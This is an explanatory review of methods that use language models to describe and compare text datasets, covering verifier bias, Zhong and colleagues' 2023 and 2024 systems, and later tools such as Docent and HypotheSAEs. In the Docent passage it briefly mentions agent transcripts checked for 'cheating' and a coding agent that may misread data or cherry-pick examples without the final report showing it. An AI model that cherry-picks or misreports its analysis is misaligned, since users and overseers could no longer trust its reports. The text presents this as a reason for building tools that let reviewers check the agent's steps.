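### Why the verifier's scores run high

The verifier's estimate is higher than the human one for all thirteen discoveries. The averages are 0.29 and 0.12.

Selection can produce such a gap. The system scores its candidates on the same exploration half that suggested them, then keeps those with high scores. Each score contains some error, so the highest scores tend to belong to candidates whose validity was overestimated. If many predicates all had a true validity of 0.10 and the estimates were off by as much as 0.10 either way, the highest estimate would be nearly 0.20. Scoring that predicate again on new samples would tend to give an estimate closer to 0.10.

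Sampling error is probably the smaller part of the error here. For "mentions lack of legroom", the verifier's p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵ implies a sampling error below 0.03, while the gap between the verifier and people is 0.22.

Mistakes by the verifier are a more likely cause. If the verifier treated every complaint about a cramped cabin as one about legroom, it would overrate the phrase on new samples too, and only a different judge would catch the error. The researchers warned crowdworkers about this kind of mistake, pointing out that a passenger who loved the flight has not necessarily praised the breakfast.

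The human figures are also imperfect. Each rests on fewer than 200 samples, and careless or neutral answers pull the averages for both corpora towards 0.5, which shrinks the difference between them. The true values may therefore lie between the human figures and the verifier's. The verifier's ranking of the thirteen was more reliable than its scores, and had a correlation of 0.71 with the human ranking. Zhong and colleagues call the scores informative but unreliable.

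Later models have the same problem. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues used 18 language models to relabel texts from 21 published social science studies. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. With the strongest models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. Even when the models' labels correctly showed a significant difference, the estimated size was often wrong.

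The models missed real differences more often than they accepted false ones. Users of a discovery system would not notice these misses, because rejected candidates never appear in the results. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, which supports Zhong and colleagues' decision to have people make the final check.

Zhong and colleagues could not afford to test how far their results depend on the wording of prompts. Baumann and colleagues found that the choice of model and prompt wording is easy to abuse. A researcher could get a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed by choosing among the models and a few paraphrases of the prompt.

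### Training a proposer on its own scores

Zhong and colleagues also trained a model on automatic checks, an early trial of the approach that Steinhardt later proposed for oversight assistants. They used Flan-T5 and small problems, each with two groups of four texts. For the groups "dog, cat, pig, cow" and "phone, laptop, desk, cup", for example, a good answer would be "mentions an animal". For each of 30,000 such problems, the model wrote eight descriptions and scored them itself, and the researchers trained it to produce the highest-scoring one.

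On new problems, average validity rose from 0.22 to 0.37 by the model's own estimate and from 0.07 to 0.10 by crowdworkers' ratings. The gain in human ratings is statistically significant (*p* = 0.02), so the training did improve the descriptions, but that gain is only a fifth of the one the model estimated. The difference may come from descriptions that the model overrates. The authors expect better verifiers to narrow this gap. Until then, anyone who trains an oversight assistant on automatic checks needs a separate human measure to know how much it has improved.

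### What the "happy moments" finding leaves open

People can confirm a difference and still misjudge its cause. Women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's do. This could be because family matters more to women's happiness, or because women mention people of every kind more often. Comparing how often each group mentions friends or colleagues would help distinguish these explanations. Zhong and colleagues suggest that language models could propose such control tests.

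The judges' own biases may also contribute to the result. Crowdworkers who associate women's activities with family may think an ambiguous account written by a woman involves family. Testing on the validation half doesn't correct for this, because the same kind of people judge it.

In another of the thirteen, the authors trained one model on MNLI and another on SNLI. They report that informal language was more common in examples that the SNLI-trained model got right and the MNLI-trained model got wrong. But they suggest that MNLI's wider range of genres helped the MNLI-trained model with informal language, which would predict the opposite. Either the reported direction or the explanation must be a mistake.

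The scoring does not penalise repetition either. For airline reviews, the system reported twice that customers found the staff rude, adding "unprofessional" in one version and "unhelpful" in the other. The total of 3,296 phrases therefore represents a smaller number of separate findings.

Anyone can tell whether a description of a happy moment mentions a child, but it takes medical training to judge whether a drug user's report describes psychedelics, and a lawyer to judge whether a contract grants an irrevocable licence. The authors left such cases out of the 21 they tested, so their test gives little evidence of how well the system would do in specialised fields.

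### Working out the question with the user

To write a goal in advance, users must know what they are looking for. The 13 researchers interviewed for *Beyond One Output* had no agreed measure of how text outputs differ, and mostly relied on what one called an "impression test". They had to look at the outputs before they could decide which kinds of variation mattered for their task.

Transluce's tool Docent lets users refine their question while analysing transcripts of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The user begins with a loose description, such as "cheating". A model reads some transcripts, drafts a rubric (precise rules for deciding whether the behaviour is present), and asks the user about unclear cases. Another model then applies the rubric to the whole collection. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce co-founder Sarah Schwettmann gives sycophancy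 as an example of a behaviour for which people struggle to agree on a definition.

Transluce no longer recommends this dialogue as the main way to use Docent. Users now ask a coding agent, which writes a short program called an analysis plan. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the program selects 100 transcripts, has a model summarise the mistakes in each one, and has another model sort the summaries into five to ten categories. The user can inspect every step and require approval before a model runs. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) says this matters because a coding agent may misread data or cherry-pick examples, and the final report would not reveal it. The UK's AI Security Institute gives a similar reason in *Transect* (2026) for building a tool that lets reviewers check a model's judgements against the transcript.

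Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to investigate why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on a set of command-line tasks. Using Docent, Transluce found that the newer model ran out of time on 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and that the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model timed out, the newer one scored 7 points higher. This makes the time limit a plausible cause, but the second comparison covers a different set of tasks from the first. Running both models again with more time would be a better test.

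Summaries can also hide details that users need. In one experiment in *Beyond One Output*, 40 people compared 20 outputs from each of two hidden prompts and answered questions such as which prompt mentioned a certain name more often. They were 10 percentage points more accurate with a plain list of outputs than with a graph that merged the shared wording. In another experiment, where people only had to say which set was more varied, the graph was better by 12 points. These experiments are close to the test Steinhardt proposes for oversight assistants, because they measure what people understand after using the tool. Zhong and colleagues did not run such a test on their 2023 system, so it is unknown whether its descriptions would help people answer questions about a corpus better than reading a sample of it.

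## Statistical models whose parameters are phrases: the 2024 framework

The 2023 system scores each phrase separately, so it can report the same complaint about rude airline staff twice. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong and colleagues fit several phrases together in a statistical model, where a second phrase with the same meaning should add little. This also lets them ask questions about a single corpus, such as which themes it contains or how those themes change over time.

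### Turning phrases into probabilities

A statistical model gives each sample a probability, and fitting the model means choosing parameters that make the observed data as probable as possible. Here some of the parameters are predicates, and each predicate has a numerical weight:

p(*x*) ∝ exp(*w* · φ(*x*))

Here, *x* is a sample from the dataset, φ(*x*) is a list of ones and zeros showing which predicates are true of it, and *w* is the list of weights. The software adds up the weights of the true predicates, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum of these exponentials over all samples so that the probabilities add up to 1.

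In his post on Steinhardt's blog, Zhong imagines historians in the year 3024 who study images posted on Twitter between 2016 and 2024. For 2020, "contains a medical concept" might have a weight of 5 and "shows athletes competing" a weight of −2. With only three images in the dataset, the probabilities would be:

| Image | Sum of weights | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 5 | 148.4 | 0.992 |
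| Athletic | −2 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0.007 |

A picture of a doctor treating a runner during a race would match both predicates, so its exponential would be exp(5 − 2), or about 20.

### Clusters, trends and classes

Zhong and colleagues get a clustering model by giving each cluster one predicate and assigning each sample to one cluster. That predicate gets a very large weight and the others get none, which spreads the probability evenly over all the samples that match. If "asks about COVID symptoms" is true of 50 messages in a corpus of 1,000, each of those messages has a probability of 1/50 under that cluster. A vaguer phrase that is true of 500 messages would give each a probability of 1/500, so the narrowest phrase that still covers the cluster fits best. Messages that match no phrase go to a background cluster, where each has a probability of 1/1,000.

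For a time series, the predicates stay the same and the weights change. The model penalises large jumps in the weights from one step to the next, so a theme can grow over months but can't appear and vanish with every new sample.

The classification model predicts which group a sample came from. It uses the same weighted sums, but each group has its own weights, and the probabilities sum to 1 over the groups instead of the samples. This is ordinary logistic regression with phrases as features. With one phrase and two groups, it is essentially the task of the 2022 paper.

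### Searching for phrases without a gradient

Computers usually fit models by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each number would affect the fit and adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that improves it. This works for the weights but not for the phrases, because a phrase such as "is sports-related" cannot be changed by a tiny amount.

Zhong and colleagues therefore begin by replacing each phrase with a vector, a list of numbers as long as a text's embedding. They multiply the vector and the embedding entry by entry and add up the results to get a score, which they use in place of the yes/no answer. The score changes smoothly with the vector, so gradient descent can find the vector that fits best.

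The software then turns the vector back into words. It sorts a selection of samples by score, and the proposer suggests what the high-scoring ones have in common. The verifier answers yes or no to whether each suggestion fits each sample, and the software keeps the five suggestions whose answers correlate best with the scores. This is much like describing a neuron from the texts that activate it.

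After this first pass, the software tries to replace weak phrases over ten rounds. In each round, it finds the phrase whose removal would worsen the fit least. It fits a new vector in that phrase's place while keeping the other phrases fixed, so the vector tends to capture something they miss. It then derives five candidate phrases from the vector and keeps the old phrase if none of them fits better.

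### Recovering known answers

The researchers tested clustering on five collections of news articles, encyclopedia entries and US congressional bills that already had topic labels. They took 2,048 texts from each collection, and each collection had between 4 and 21 topics. For the other two models, they translated some *New York Times* articles into Spanish, French and German. In the main time series, twelve features of topic, place and language became more and less common in waves. In the classification test, each of 20 groups had its own combination of topic, place and language, such as English-language articles about sport in Japan.

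They matched the phrases with the true labels and measured the agreement by F1 score, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Clustering | Time series | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Candidates chosen at random, without the vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| No replacement of weak phrases | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Simply prompting a language model for phrases | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
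| Full algorithm, time order shuffled | – | 0.47 | – |
| GoalEx | 0.62 | – | – |
| K-means | 0.65 | – | – |
| Topic model | 0.43 | – | – |

Both halves of the algorithm help, and the drop after shuffling shows that the time series model uses the order of the texts. K-means, a standard method that groups similar embeddings, scores about the same as the full algorithm but produces no descriptions. The phrases therefore make the clusters readable with almost no loss of accuracy.

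Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023) introduced GoalEx, an earlier method built only for clustering, in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*. A language model reads the user's goal and part of the corpus, then proposes many possible clusters. GoalEx sorts the texts into these clusters and uses integer linear programming, a technique for making the best set of yes/no choices, to select clusters that cover most texts with little overlap. The 2024 algorithm performs as well as GoalEx, even though it isn't specialised for clustering and uses the same settings on every dataset, while GoalEx used different settings for different datasets.

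An F1 score of 0.64 can make the clusters look worse than they are. In one collection, the algorithm grouped animals and plants together as "a specific species of plant or animal", but they had separate labels. A cluster that contains every animal but is half plants scores only 0.67 for animals, although a reader might find the grouping sensible.

The wording of the phrases improved less than the grouping. GPT-4 rated how closely each phrase matched the true description in meaning. For clustering, the average rating was 0.57 for the full algorithm, 0.54 with either half of it removed, and 0.45 for simple prompting.

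### What people ask ChatGPT for

Zhong and colleagues then used the models to study AI systems, starting with WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They argue that developers who know what people use a chatbot for could collect better training data or ban harmful uses they had not foreseen.

They clustered the opening messages of 1,024 or 2,048 conversations (the paper gives both figures) into six categories, then divided each into four subcategories. A traditional topic model produced one topic with the top words "ar prompt description detailed", and the researchers had to read samples to learn that it was about prompts for image generators. Their own method described this use as "requesting graphic design prompts".

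The full taxonomy is less tidy, and it still has the redundancy of the 2023 system even though the phrases were fitted jointly. The first category, writing screenplays, overlaps with the second, writing or editing text. Three subcategories use nearly the same request, for dialogue from an animated series called *Jane*, as their example. "Summarization of information" appears under requests for feedback, where it doesn't belong.

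Sample size is a bigger obstacle to finding harmful uses. If one conversation in 10,000 involved a dangerous request, a sample of 2,048 would probably contain none. Even if it contained one or two, six broad categories would be unlikely to reveal them. Developers can use the taxonomy to learn about common uses, but they would need to search many more conversations to find rare misuse.

The researchers fitted the time series model to 1,000 messages and found that requests for stories and other creative writing became more common. To see how much a trend could vary by chance, they shuffled the messages 100 times and plotted the range of the resulting curves.

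### A recommender that drives users away

The researchers also simulated a social network whose recommendations gradually drive away one group of users. Liberals and conservatives each begin as half of the users. In every round, a classifier learns which of 2,000 tweets people will like, and the network promotes the top 20%. A group shrinks if many of the promoted tweets oppose its views:

new liberal share = *b*λ / [*b*λ + *a*(1 − λ)]

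Here λ is the current liberal share, *a* is the share of promoted tweets that are not liberal, and *b* is the share that are not conservative. With equal groups, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4, the liberal share falls from 50% to 33% in one round. The classifier then learns from a more conservative audience, so the liberal share falls further in the next round.

GPT-4o wrote tweets to match the simulated data, and the time series model looked for trends over ten rounds. It found that more tweets expressed "patriotic sentiments", more championed "specific policies", and fewer asked a question to engage the audience. Zhong and colleagues say these phrases exactly recover the real trends, which were towards more conservative, more political and less engaging tweets.

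That is generous, because "patriotic" is only a clue to "conservative", and someone who did not know how the simulation worked would have to guess the connection. As printed, the formula for liking a tweet also has only conservatives respond to the tweet's politics, so the network favours conservative tweets from the first round, even with equal groups. The experiment shows that the model can pick up a strong trend in a small simulation, but the phrases do not reveal the feedback loop that caused it.

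### Where Llama 3 beats Claude 3 Opus

A single score can hide differences between AI models. In 2024, Meta's Llama-3-70B and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had similar ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers to their own prompts. Zhong and colleagues fitted the classification model with three phrases to predict which of the two won. Llama did better when the prompt "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question", and worse when it "presents a technical question" or "contains code snippets". The Arena's maintainers had reached similar conclusions by hand. This agreement supports the phrases, but it doesn't test them on other users, because the maintainers also supplied the data.

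Sobhani, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can Categorize System Inputs for Performance Analysis*, compared the same two models with a simpler method. A language model proposes categories of prompts, a second step removes vague ones, and a third measures how often each AI model wins in the remaining categories. The second step rejected a category about "abstract scenarios", for example, because it was unclear exactly what belonged in it. On 1,000 prompts, the method narrowed 128 proposed categories to 67 clear ones, and then to 7 distinct ones with unusual results.

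For Llama and Claude, the researchers used 30% of 770 votes to find categories and the rest to test them. Llama won 52% of the test votes overall:

| Category | Llama's share of wins |
|---|---|
| Psychological insight | 60% |
| Logical reasoning | 47% |
| Jokes and humour | 45% |
| Knowledge of fictional universes | 41% |
| Improving professional communication | 35% |

Only the result for professional communication was statistically significant after a correction for testing five categories, but the abstract also reports that Llama is worse at humour and better at psychological insight. The high score for psychological insight fits the 2024 finding about open-ended questions, while the low score for humour is hard to reconcile with the maintainers' view that Llama was better at creative tasks. Either score could be due to chance because there were so few votes.

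Crowdworkers agreed fairly well with Claude 3 Opus about which prompts fit a category. When they chose which of two prompts fit, a majority agreed with the model on 92% of 321 pairs. When they judged one prompt at a time, which is closer to what the method does, agreement was 83%.

The clearest findings came from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark with more data. GPT-4o solved 60% of the problems overall but only 37% of those about network operations, a significant drop. Sobhani and colleagues also point out that the weaker CodeLlama-70B beat GPT-4o in this category, but its lead was less than two percentage points. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a list of a model's weaknesses a "weakness profile" and build theirs from a tree of increasingly specific abilities.

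### Images and mathematics

A predicate can also be true or false of an image. Zhong and colleagues used captions from a dataset that records how well people remember pictures. They found that tranquil scenes were less memorable and that emotions and facial expressions were more memorable, which agrees with earlier research. VisDiff, an earlier system by Zhong, Steinhardt and others, is a special case of the classification model because it finds a single phrase that distinguishes two sets of images.

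Users can steer the phrases by adding an instruction to the proposer's prompt. When the researchers asked the model to cluster maths problems by the skills needed to solve them, it recovered all five areas in the dataset, although the researchers had set the number of clusters to five. Problems that fit one of the phrases, "requires geometric reasoning", usually contain neither "geometric" nor "reasoning".

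### Slow, and often redundant

The verifier has to check every candidate phrase on every sample. The WildChat taxonomy involved about 100 phrases and 1,024 messages, or roughly 100,000 calls to a language model. Rate limits, rather than cost, kept the datasets small. All the applications together cost at most $50.

Zhong and colleagues also admit that they only "eye-balled" the results of the applications and did not measure how useful the phrases were. They recommend the algorithm for research only, partly because it is unclear how people would use it in practice.

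Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested it against a method of their own in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their method, HypotheSAEs, first trains a sparse autoencoder on the texts' embeddings, before it looks at the outcome the user wants to explain. It then selects the features that best predict the outcome, and a language model describes only those. BERTopic, the third method in this comparison, clusters embeddings and has a language model label the clusters:

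| Measure | HypotheSAEs | 2024 framework | BERTopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, five Wikipedia topics | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| F1, fifteen Wikipedia topics | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| F1, five topics of US bills | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Significant phrases out of 60, on three real datasets | 45 | 24 | 23 |
| Cost on speeches from Congress | $1.29 | $69.92 | $0.19 |
| Time on the same speeches | 18 minutes | 15 hours | 3 minutes |

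The cost gap is even larger per speech, because HypotheSAEs used 114,000 speeches and the 2024 framework used only 20,000. A phrase counted as significant only if it improved predictions of the outcome on new texts when combined with the same method's other phrases. Of the 2024 framework's 60 phrases, 36 made no detectable improvement.

The test behind the F1 scores probably puts the 2024 framework at a disadvantage. The researchers merged the target topics under one yes/no label, and each method had to work out which topics were in the mix. A vector can separate the whole mixture from the other texts without matching any single topic. In Zhong's own clustering test, which had no merged label, the framework scored 0.51 on Wikipedia topics. But a developer who wants to know why a model fails faces the same difficulty, since failures with several causes also share one label.

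Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a description can lose. Take an outcome between 0 and 1, such as whether a headline gets more clicks than its rival. A feature's separation is the difference in the average outcome between texts that have it and texts that don't. For a phrase that describes the feature:

separation of the phrase ≥ separation of the feature − δ

δ is small when the phrase and the feature apply to nearly the same texts. If 90% of the texts that match the phrase activate the feature, and the reverse is also true, and both are absent from at least 95% of all texts, δ is at most 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11. A feature with a separation of 0.30 then guarantees a phrase with at least 0.19. The guarantee is worthless for a vector that no phrase describes well, however well the vector itself predicts the outcome.

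### Newer ways to find features

Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argue that they are especially good at finding new ones. For example, Jiang and colleagues used autoencoder features to study the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model, and found that maths prompts in a particular format led the trained model to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers. This goes further than the WildChat taxonomy because the researchers could use a pattern in the data to identify a behaviour to look for in the model.

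Better language models may also have changed which part of the process is weakest. In the 2022 and 2023 systems, the verifier made many mistakes. *ClusterFusion* (2025) divides clustering into proposing topics and assigning texts to them. It finds that assignment has little room to improve, while the choice of topics limits the quality of the result. But topics are among the easier things to check, and language models still often make errors on the subtler categories of social science.

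Such algorithms may still be needed even when a model can read a whole dataset at once. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, tested this with 200 artificial cover letters for a job at Google. They planted 16 features for the methods to find, such as years of experience and knowledge of the programming language Python. GPT-5.4, reading all the letters or a sample of them, missed some of the features and merged others.

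Their own method recovered all 16. A language model compares letters two at a time, naming the features on which they differ and the letter that is stronger on each. A statistical model then estimates every letter's score on every feature:

P(the judge mentions the feature) = σ(*f*(Δ) + γ)

P(the judge favours the first letter, if it mentions the feature) = σ(Δ + β)

σ converts any number into a probability, and Δ is the difference between the two letters' scores. *f* grows with the size of the difference, whichever letter is ahead, and γ is the judge's general tendency to mention that feature. β is its bias towards the letter it reads first. If two letters are equally good and β is 0.4, the judge favours the first one 60% of the time. The 2022 system swapped the order to cancel this bias, whereas Arnaudo and colleagues estimate it and correct for it.

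The scores also show how much of a quality each letter has, which a yes/no predicate cannot do. But the researchers designed the planted features to be nearly independent. In real applications, experience, education and skills tend to go together, which makes them harder to tell apart.
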